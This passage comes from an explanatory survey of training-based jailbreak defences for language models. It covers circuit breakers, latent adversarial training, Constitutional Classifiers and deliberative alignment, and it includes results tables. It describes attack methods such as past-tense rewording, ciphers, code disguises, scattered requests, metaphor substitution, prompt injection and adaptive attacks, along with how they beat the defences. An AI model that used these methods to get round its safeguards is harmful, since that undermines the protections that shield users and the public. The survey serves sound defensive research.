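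Three more of these methods are meant to cover attacks that nobody has listed. Two act on activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text, and one changes where in a response the model learns to refuse. All three still train on harmful text or requests paired with a desired behaviour, without giving a principle or reason for it.

### Circuit breakers

Many differently disguised requests can lead to the same harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore train on the answer and largely ignore how the request is disguised. Their method changes the model's activations on harmful text so that the model can no longer continue it coherently.

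The procedure keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and uses two data sets. One contains harmful responses. If the model already refuses well, the researchers remove the request and keep only the response, so that refusal doesn't stop the harmful activations from appearing. The other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, some correct refusals. At step $t$ of $T$, the training loss is

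$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\max\big(0,\cos(h_s,h'_s)\big)+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\lVert h_r-h'_r\rVert_2$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_r$ are the original model's activations on a harmful text and on a text from the other set, $h'_s$ and $h'_r$ are the corresponding activations of the model being trained, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the activations on harmful text away from their original direction, and the second keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. During training, the weight on the first term falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, while the weight on the second rises from 0 to $\alpha/2$.

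Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers on Mistral 7B with ordinary refusal training and with R2D2, an adversarially trained version of Mistral. R2D2's adversarial training used only one kind of attack, an automated search for strings of characters to add to a request. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Refusal training | Adversarial training (R2D2) | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
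| Automated search for character strings | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 |
| Other languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 |
| Harmful opening supplied for the response | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 |

R2D2 resisted hand-written jailbreaks and attacks in other languages far better than the refusal-trained model, although it had not been trained on either. It was only slightly better against an attacker model that rewrites the request, and the past-tense attack of Andriushchenko and Flammarion succeeded against it 98% of the time. Adversarial training on one family of attacks can evidently protect against others, but the protection is uneven and hard to predict from the training data. The two models also had different fine-tuning histories, so adversarial training may not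 account for the whole difference.

Circuit breakers did better on average and barely changed the model's score on a test of general conversation, which went from 7.60 to 7.53 out of 10. R2D2 scored 6.00 on the same test. But the set of ordinary texts included XSTest, so a good score on XSTest afterwards would not be independent evidence against over-refusal.

### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also avoids the need to list attack texts, because it attacks the model's activations directly during training. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version in which each attack tries to elicit a particular harmful response.

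Suppose $f_\theta$ turns a request $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ turns those activations into a response. Each harmful request comes with a refusal $y$ and a harmful response $\tilde y$. In simplified form, the attacker's step finds a small change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the harmful response as likely as possible:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

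The loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to produce the given response, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The developer's step then leaves the change in place and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the model refuses anyway:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

Sheshadri and colleagues apply the same min-max idea to activations instead of pixels or words. They attack four layers at once and change only the activations that belong to the request. They also train on harmless conversations to preserve the model's other behaviour.

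The table shows their results for Llama-3 8B, again as success rates in per cent. The last column combines latent attacks with similar attacks on the numbers that represent the input words.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful opening supplied for the response | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
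| Automated search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Automated search (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples in the prompt, with a search | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The additional refusal training stopped every plain request but left the model more vulnerable to rewritten requests than before. The model trained with latent attacks did at least as well in every row, although none of the rewritten requests had appeared in its training. This method needed about nine times the computation of refusal training and lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 63.9% to 61.3%. The researchers also managed to break the model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

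A limit on the size of $\delta$ means that training covers only activations near those of the original request. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, identify a further limitation. If every latent attack steers the model towards a prepared harmful response, the model practises resisting only that sort of failure. Their method instead learns many attack directions at an early layer and measures how each one shifts the activations at a later layer, averaged over harmful requests. It puts these average shifts $c_1,\dots,c_K$ side by side in a matrix $C$ and chooses the directions that maximise the matrix's nuclear norm, which satisfies

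$$\lVert C\rVert_*\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert c_k\rVert_2$$

The two sides are equal only when the shifts are all at right angles. Two identical shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles give 2, so the attacker gains by finding different ways to make the model fail. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these shifts and to treat harmless ones as before.

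The benefit was greatest for an attack that hides requests in computer code. On a harmfulness scale where lower is better, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.3. The method of Sheshadri and colleagues lowered this only to 19.9, while training on the more varied attacks lowered it to 6.3. Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. For requests in other languages, the original model scored 15.8. The older method already did well, lowering this to 6.4, and the new one lowered it to 3.7. This again suggests that robustness to a change of language is comparatively easy to obtain.

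An ablation supports the explanation. With the rest of training held constant, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both did better than a single direction aimed at a prepared response. Fine-tuning without latent attacks fitted the training refusals best but gave much weaker protection, so low training loss was a poor predictor of robustness.

It is less clear how new the code attack was to the model. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that some learned directions produced coding-style, multilingual or role-play responses, so the model was trained to refuse in those modes without seeing the corresponding attack texts. This helps a developer who doesn't know what the next attack will be, but only if the search happens to reach the right mode. Over-refusal also rose, from 5.6% to 12.5% on Qwen and from 10.0% to 19.5% on Llama, though the older method raised it further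 on both.

### Refusing partway through a response

In most safety data, a refusal comes at the start of the response or not at all. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, found that models therefore learn to refuse mainly at the start. Across 800 attacks, Llama-3 70B Instruct refused 441 times within the first five tokens and only twice after that. So an attack that gets the model past its opening words usually succeeds, even if the answer only becomes clearly harmful later.

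Their training uses a safe response $r$ and a harmful response $\hat r$ to each harmful request $q$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(r\mid q,\hat r_{<k})\big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid q,\hat r_{<t})\Big]$$

In the first term, the model reads a harmful opening of random length, $\hat r_{<k}$, and learns to continue with the safe response. In the second, it reads the harmful response up to each position $t$ and learns to write "sorry" next. The harmful words serve only as context, so the model isn't trained to write them.

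With 3,000 harmful requests, the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3 70B fell from 70.6% under ordinary safety training to 8.8%. The effect depended heavily on how the training used harmful text. Training with harmful openings alone cut the success rate of an attack that has the model complete an unfinished text from 95% to 25%, but it didn't help against an attack that hides the request in code, which went from 86% to 88%. Training the model to say "sorry" at every position cut the code attack's success rate to 28%, and combining the two methods cut it to 21.5%. A standard method that trains on preferences between the same safe and harmful responses left it at 87.5%.

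The training also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless requests on XSTest from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data brought the rate back to 18.0% on the remaining questions, while average attack success rose to 13.2%. Since the added questions and the test questions came from the same collection, the improvement may be smaller for other harmless requests. Yuan and colleagues also wrote one attack specifically against their method, and the model resisted it, but they don't claim that every adaptive attack would fail.

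### What adaptive attackers did to the results

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, using automated searches, reinforcement learning and more than 500 human participants. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, attack success rates were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the lowest success rate highlighted for an automated attack was 71%.

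Three of the 12 defenses relied on training against attacks. Attacks on one of them, circuit breakers, reached a 100% success rate. The other two address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. Against one of these, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Its training had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks without removing the weakness they exploited.

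The human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario they attempted. Nasr and colleagues compared them directly with the automated search on a subset of these scenarios, and the search succeeded in 69%. A developer who tests only with an automated attacker can therefore still overestimate a defence.

The researchers showed that these defences can fail, but did not try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break them. A defence that turns a one-minute attack into a week's work would count as broken here, but could still be useful.

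The tests also provide no evidence that training on principles works better than training on examples, because none of the other nine defences trained the chatbot on the reasons for its rules. Those defences added instructions to the prompt, filtered messages or relied on information hidden from the attacker.

### Which grades of novelty examples cover

The case for training on examples is strongest when the attack is already known and only its wording or target changes. Developers can block almost all such attacks with modest effort, provided they include enough similar but harmless prompts in the training data to control over-refusal. Variants within a known family are somewhat harder to block, but Peng and colleagues show that a defence can stop most of them using one observed attack per strategy.

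Training on attack examples can generalize to new families of attack. R2D2, circuit breakers, and training with latent attacks or with refusals at every position all reduced the success of attacks absent from their training data, often by large margins. The results are less reliable than those for known attacks, and methods that train on varied failures or on harmful content itself have the better record. Past-tense and code attacks still got past defences that worked against several other families, including some that look more unusual.

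There is little evidence on whether training on attack examples carries over to a new setting, such as from chat to tool use. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to AI agents, which take actions with tools, and reported considerable reductions in harmful actions under attack. This shows that the method can work for agents, but not that a model trained only on chat will also refuse harmful requests when it uses tools.

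Training on a fixed collection of attacks has not protected models against adaptive attackers. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks during training, which has produced meaningful robustness within the set of changes it searches. That evidence comes mainly from image classifiers. Latent adversarial training follows the same approach for language models, but it was not among the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues attacked.

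## Jailbreak resistance in models trained on written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI have both used written rules in safety training and published results on how well the resulting systems resist jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues did not test this kind of training. In some of these systems, the rules are used only to help produce training data, and the model under attack is not given them. In others, the model has the rules in its prompt or recalls them from training before it answers.

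### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues start with a model trained to be helpful, which usually complies with harmful requests. They ask it to criticise its own response using a principle from the constitution, then to rewrite the response. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommends a hacking tool. It then writes a critique saying that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and revises its response to advise against it. The researchers can repeat these steps with other principles. They then fine-tune the model on the original request and the final revision, leaving out the principle and the critique.

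The next stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two responses, A and B, to each harmful request. A feedback model reads both along with a principle and judges which is better. Its probabilities for the two choices become the label:

$$p_A=\frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

A preference model learns from these labels to give each response a score $r$. The usual loss is

$$L=-\,p_A\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p_A)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

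where $\sigma$ turns a difference between scores into a probability. If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, then $p_A$ is 0.75, and the loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 higher than B. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write responses that score highly.

The constitution therefore influences the chatbot only through revised responses and scores, and the scores can have errors that aren't in the constitution. If the preference model gives high scores to any response that sounds concerned, the chatbot can get high scores just by sounding concerned.

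Bai and colleagues also wanted a model that explains its objections instead of evading the question, and they wanted to be able to change the training objective without collecting new human labels. These practical motives are unrelated to unseen attacks.

### One general principle or many specific ones

A long constitution can only list harms that its writers thought of. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) tested a single principle that tells the model roughly to do what is best for humanity. The largest dialogue models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power, although the principle didn't mention such goals. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over specific harms.

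*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares the method with legal interpretation, adds that the model trained on the general principle detected harmfulness better than one trained on human feedback. It also warns that the model has to infer what "good for humanity" means from its earlier training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others, and that developers may not notice the resulting bias before release.

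A one-line principle is useful only alongside the model's general knowledge, much as the goal concept in the box-stacking program was useful only alongside a theory of weights and volumes. It therefore makes sense that Kundu and colleagues report success with their largest models. Their result is good evidence that a principle can cover harms nobody listed, but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, which may disguise a familiar harm in a new way.

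### Written rules that generate examples for a filter

Anthropic later used a constitution to train separate classifiers that monitor a chatbot's conversations and block harmful ones. The constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) lists harmful categories, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without harmlessness training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless responses.

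The researchers then expand this data by translating it, paraphrasing it and disguising it with known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The classifiers are trained on these labelled examples, so the method combines the two kinds of training. The written rules determine which subjects the data cover and where the boundary lies, and much of the preparation for attacks comes from adversarial training.

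One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the chatbot's output as it appears. For an output of $T$ tokens $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$ (harmful or not), the output classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T})+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum penalises wrong predictions from every opening portion of the output, so the classifier learns to predict early whether the whole response will be harmful. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-word prediction loss, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from a normal language model. The system can stop a response partway through, which serves the same purpose as the mid-response refusals of Yuan and colleagues.

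Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. They invited 405 participants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. Participants tried to make the system answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, no participant submitted a report with answers to all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six answers.

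The prototype also refused far more harmless requests than later versions did. For a more practical version, the researchers trained new classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons. The chatbot refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary user traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

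These held-out attempts included novel ones, but the classifiers had trained on many known techniques and combinations of them. The result therefore doesn't show how they would have performed against an entire family of attacks missing from their training data. It also doesn't show how much the constitution contributed, because no comparison classifier was trained on the same attacks with examples from another source.

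### New attacks on the filter

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that the classifiers often missed in further red teaming. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material and has the chatbot reassemble it. The other has the chatbot answer in substitute terms or metaphors that look harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the question. Some of these attacks also make the chatbot less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues still consider the attacks a concern because the loss varies so much that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

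To fix this, they built an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the response together with the conversation that led to it. They trained it on the same kind of rule-based synthetic data as before, with no special training for its new role. They also built a cascade that uses less compute, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

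Red teamers attacked each system with eight questions. The researchers classed a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful detail on more than five of them. The table shows the number of these vulnerabilities.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
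| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |

Red teamers found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four, so the difference could easily be chance. If the improvement is real, it came mainly from giving the classifier more context. The deductive account of learning predicts this, since even a correct rule fails when the classifier can't see the facts needed to apply it.

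Four of the 13 strategies against the older design got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and took an average of 27 hours to find. The 2025 prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it was much more likely to refuse. The researchers set the later system to refuse only 0.1% of a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, which probably explains part of the difference.

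The production version adds linear probes, very small classifiers that read the chatbot's own activations, and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found an attack that made the chatbot answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Bounty participants had also found no such attack on the cascade without probes, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. So when a large group of attackers fails, that is good evidence that a system is hard to break, but a more skilled group may still succeed.

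### Classifiers that read the policy

Changing a Constitutional Classifier's rules means generating new data and retraining the classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes classifiers that instead receive a written policy with the text to judge, and reason about how the policy applies. A website could add a rule against selling concert tickets above face value, and the classifier could use it immediately.

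OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the right label under every policy. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI developed it from. The smaller one got 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for its general-purpose counterpart. All four models can reason and had the policies in the prompt, so the gain of 11 to 14 points must come from the additional training. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than most in this area, but it measures classification, not resistance to attack.

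How the models would handle a truly new policy also remains unclear, because the policies were OpenAI's own and OpenAI does not report whether the models had trained on them. On ToxicChat, a public set of messages to a chatbot, the researchers used a short policy adapted from their internal ones. The larger model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that are toxic with the share of toxic messages flagged, rose from 76.7% to 79.3%. GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored slightly higher at 81.0%.

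OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. This is one of the few direct comparisons of written rules and examples by a laboratory. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* concludes that policy reading works best when training data are scarce or the rules may change. However, a new policy is a different problem from a new attack, because a new policy changes what the classifier should block, while an attack hides something the policy already covers.

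Training a model to apply policies did not make it generally harder to manipulate. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against. On known jailbreaks, the larger model did about as well as before the training or slightly better, but the smaller one did worse in every category. When a user message tried to override the developer's instructions and make the model grant access, the larger model resisted 72.8% of the time, down from 78.0%, and the smaller one 51.2%, down from 63.9%. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning can misstate the policy they are meant to interpret.

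### Deliberative alignment

A model can also learn the policy well enough to apply it when it isn't in the prompt. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to teach models to do this, and used it on its o-series models, beginning with o1. These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

The process starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each request in the new training set, OpenAI puts the relevant part of its specification in the prompt, and the model writes reasoning that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A judge model that can read the specification filters out poor responses. OpenAI then deletes the specification from the prompts, as Wang and colleagues do with their guidelines, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the specification, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, this step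 is in simplified form

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)\big],\qquad (z,y)\sim\pi_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot\mid x,s)$$

The starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ receives the specification $s$ but the trained model $\pi_\theta$ does not, so the trained model can reproduce the reasoning only by learning what $s$ contains. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the judge rewards responses that comply with $s$.

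In an example OpenAI published, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution cipher how an adult website can take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recognises the encoding as an attempt to get around the policy, works through the rule on helping people break the law, and refuses. Only part of this depends on the principle, because the model had to decode the request before it could apply any rule.

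OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, a set of known jailbreaks, and on XSTest, a test of over-refusal. The jailbreak score measures how safely a model responds to the most effective 10% of techniques for each request, which is stricter than averaging over all of them. The o1 models had the best combination of results, resisting more jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but gives no figures in its announcement.

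The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models without this training. Attackers could design new ones to exploit the model's reasoning, for example by leading it to assume that someone asking how to steal card details is a security professional. Even rewording a request in the past tense usually got around the training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in open models trained this way to the base model.

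Training a model on the answers of one trained this way does not replace the training itself. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on o1-mini's refusals to protect them against jailbreaks in other languages, but this made them less safe. The models learned only from o1-mini's responses, not its reasoning. The result fits OpenAI's view that the reasoning matters, but the models were also much smaller than o1-mini, and isolating the effect of the reasoning would have required training another set of models on it.

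### Capability and thinking time

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of the specification, because the models also differ in the amount of reasoning they do, their general training, and their ability. OpenAI presents deliberative alignment as an example of using better capabilities to improve safety. If that is right, some of the benefit comes from the capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro are even less suitable as controls, because they come from other companies with different policies and training data.

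Evidence on the effect of thinking time is mixed. Mowshowitz notes that o1 does somewhat better on these tests with more computation for reasoning. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) gives models a specification at answer time and has them consider its behavioural rules, then its safety rules, and then revise the whole response. Each step alone helped only a little, considering both sets of rules helped more, and adding the revision helped most. These gains came without further training, so explicit reasoning can help a model follow rules it already has. However, the gains were in compliance with the specification in general, not just in resistance to jailbreaks.

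*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that a reasoning model's internal state at the start of its thinking strongly indicates whether it will refuse or comply, and that later thinking often has little influence on the decision. In such cases, a policy cited halfway through the reasoning may justify a decision the model has already made. Deliberative alignment could then help largely by changing the model's first reaction to a request. That would count against thinking time as the main explanation, but it wouldn't show that the specification was responsible, because ordinary refusal training also changes first reactions.

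To separate these effects, a laboratory could train four versions of one model on the same requests: one with neither the specification's text nor reasoning before the answer, one with each alone, and one with both. Suppose a new family of attacks succeeds 40% of the time against the version with neither, 25% with reasoning alone, 35% with the specification alone, and 10% with both. Comparing only the first and last versions would show that the two changes together lower the success rate by 30 percentage points. The specification would lower it by 5 points without reasoning and 15 points with it, but a comparison like the one between o1 and GPT-4o would not show either number.

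## Direct comparisons in open models

Outside researchers cannot retrain o1 with its specification left out, but they can train two copies of an open model on the same harmful requests, one with refusals alone and one with refusals that follow written reasoning. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1, and their results strongly favour training with reasoning. Later studies with other models and attacks are less favourable, and some raise doubts about how much the rules themselves contribute.

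### Bare and reasoned refusals

The experiment started from base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which have had no safety training. In the main version, each copy trained on 5,000 plainly harmful requests and 30,000 helpful ones. GPT-4o wrote the responses for both copies. For one, it simply refused the harmful requests, and for the other, it followed a set of guidelines, reasoned step by step and then refused. Because the same model wrote both sets, a stronger teacher can't explain the difference between the copies. But the researchers didn't match the amount of text, so the second copy had much more to learn from.

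They then tested five kinds of attack that the training data did not contain:

- jailbreak chat, a set of popular hand-written jailbreaks from a public website;
- a cipher attack, which uses role-play to convince the model that the conversation is in code;
- rewording in the past tense;
- persuasion, which usually places the request in an invented scenario;
- PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, and the defence fails if any of about 60 versions succeeds.

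The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Attack | 8B, refusal training | 8B, guided reasoning | 70B, refusal training | 70B, guided reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak chat | 45.5 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Cipher | 58.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 96.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

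Both kinds of training stopped nearly all plain requests, so a test without disguises would have shown almost no difference between them. The average success rate of the disguised attacks other than PAIR fell from 61% to 16% on the small model and from 69% to 15% on the large one, with the largest drops for jailbreak chat and the cipher. PAIR still succeeded more than half the time.

More data helped guided reasoning more reliably than it helped refusal training. A smaller version of the experiment used only 800 harmful and 2,500 helpful requests. With the larger data set, jailbreak chat succeeded against the refusal-trained 8B model 45.5% of the time, up from 31.5%, and persuasion succeeded 92% of the time, up from 84%. With guided reasoning, persuasion's success rate fell from 72% to 44%, and no attack became more successful. However, harmful requests make up 14% of the large set, compared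 with 24% of the small one, which may have made the refusal-trained model more willing to comply.

Three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the large data set. On Qwen2, for example, the attack success rate fell from 54% to 4.5% for jailbreak chat and from 92% to 1% for the cipher. The only reversal was on Gemma 2 with the small data set, where guided reasoning raised the success rate of plain requests from 30.5% to 39%. This resembles Ludan and colleagues' finding that learning to write explanations can interfere with a model's main task.

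The study has two weaknesses. The judge, Llama Guard 3, had also filtered the reasoned refusals before training, so the model trained on them learned from responses the judge had already approved. This bias is probably small, because a bare refusal would normally pass the same judge. The more serious weakness is that the study did not test for over-refusal. Wang and colleagues tested coding, mathematics and tool use, where the guided models did slightly better on average, but not harmless requests that sound dangerous or look like jailbreaks, so some of the gain could come from the guided models refusing more often in general.

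### What the guidelines taught

The guidelines contain very little about ethics. Under them, the model must break its thinking into steps, starting with a budget of six, and try several approaches. It must then reflect on its progress and give its reasoning a safety score between 0 and 1, where a score below 0.5 means seriously harmful content that must not reach the public. Finally, it must review its thinking and adjust its answer to the scores. The guidelines include no explanation of why a particular harm is wrong or how to tell a security test from a break-in. The researchers considered adding guidelines on social values, user intent and historical context but left them out for simplicity.

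The training data still contained some reasons, because GPT-4o often noted that a request was illegal or dangerous. But the written guidance was mostly a procedure for checking an answer. Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the guidance mattered by training versions of an 8B model on the small data set with one part added at a time.

| Training | Plain request | Jailbreak chat | Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
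| Refusal training | 7.5 | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Reasoning steps only | 2.0 | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Reasoning steps and self-checking | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Reasoning steps, self-checking and an answer tied to the check | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Reasoning steps alone almost eliminated successful cipher attacks but made hardly any difference to jailbreak chat. Most of the improvement on jailbreak chat came from self-checking, and requiring the answer to follow from the check more than halved the remaining successful attacks.

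The models' responses to one jailbreak show why. The user asks for help planning a violent protest and requests two replies, one of them from an uninhibited character. The model with reasoning steps alone writes that the request is illegal and harmful, then gives both replies because the user asked for two. The model with self-checking gives its draft a safety score of 0.0 and answers anyway. Only the full version refers back to its lowest score and refuses. All three models identified the harm, but in the first two that judgement did not determine the answer. Ross and colleagues' models could not use their reasons either, because they wrote them after answering, whereas these two models wrote their reasons first and still did not act on them.

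In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built their Answer-Then-Check method around such a check. But the ablation by Wang and colleagues doesn't show that checking is enough for harder attacks, because it leaves out past-tense, persuasion and PAIR attacks, the three that the full method handled worst.

Guided training also improved skills unrelated to safety. Trained on the small data set, the 8B model scored 8.3% on school mathematics problems after refusal training and 66.9% after guided training. Much of what the model learned was evidently how to work through problems in general, which makes it harder to attribute the improvement in safety to a principle.

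### What refusal-trained models already know

Wang and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves a model with more knowledge about safety than it uses. They sampled many responses to each attack and counted the attack as successful only if every response was unsafe. If $u_x$ is the probability that a single response to attack $x$ is unsafe, the success rate with $N$ samples is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_N=\mathbb{E}_x\big[u_x^{\,N}\big]$$

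For the refusal-trained 8B model, persuasion attacks succeeded 92% of the time when the model gave only its most likely response. This fell to 64% with eight samples and 32% with 64 samples. The success rate of Jailbreak chat attacks fell from 45.5% to 20.5% and then 5%. The model could refuse many of these attacks, but did not do so reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacks did not exceed the model's abilities, and that safety training should draw out what it already knows.

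This measure makes the model look much safer than it is. If a model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, the chance that it complies eight times in a row is $0.9^8$, or 43%, so the measured success rate falls by about half although the model is no safer. A model that refused a random 5% of all requests, including harmless ones, would refuse at least once in 64 attempts 96% of the time. The researchers would have to sample just as many responses to harmless requests in the same disguises, and find fewer refusals, to show that the occasional refusals reflect knowledge of harm.

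*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* runs a stricter version of the test, though on models that had learned safety reasoning. It sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In a considerable share of cases where a model's single response was unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. Occasional random refusals can't produce a majority, so these models usually recognised the right response but sometimes failed to give it.

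Wang and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity. In the refusal-trained model, disguised harmful requests overlapped with helpful requests and were separate from plain harmful ones. After guided training, almost all the attacks were clearly separate from helpful requests. According to the bound of Dai and colleagues, this separation should help a refusal carry over from one form of a request to another. Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training produced the same separation without any written reasons, so it isn't specific to reasoning.

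### Against stronger example training

Refusal training is the weakest form of example training, so it is easy to beat. Wang and colleagues also compared their method with published models trained by two other methods. Circuit breakers disrupt a model's internal activity on harmful text, and latent adversarial training attacks that activity during training. All three methods started from Llama-3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety. Success rates are again in per cent.

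| Attack | Original model | Guided reasoning | Circuit breakers | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak chat | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cipher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 21.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Persuasion | 32.0 | 26.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The original model already resisted the first three attacks, so only the past-tense and persuasion attacks are useful for comparing the methods. Guided reasoning helped considerably against past-tense attacks but barely against persuasion, where the attack success rate fell from 32% to 26%. With only 50 persuasion attacks, that is three fewer successes and could be chance. Thirteen persuasion attacks still succeeded against guided reasoning, compared with one or two against each of the other methods, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance.

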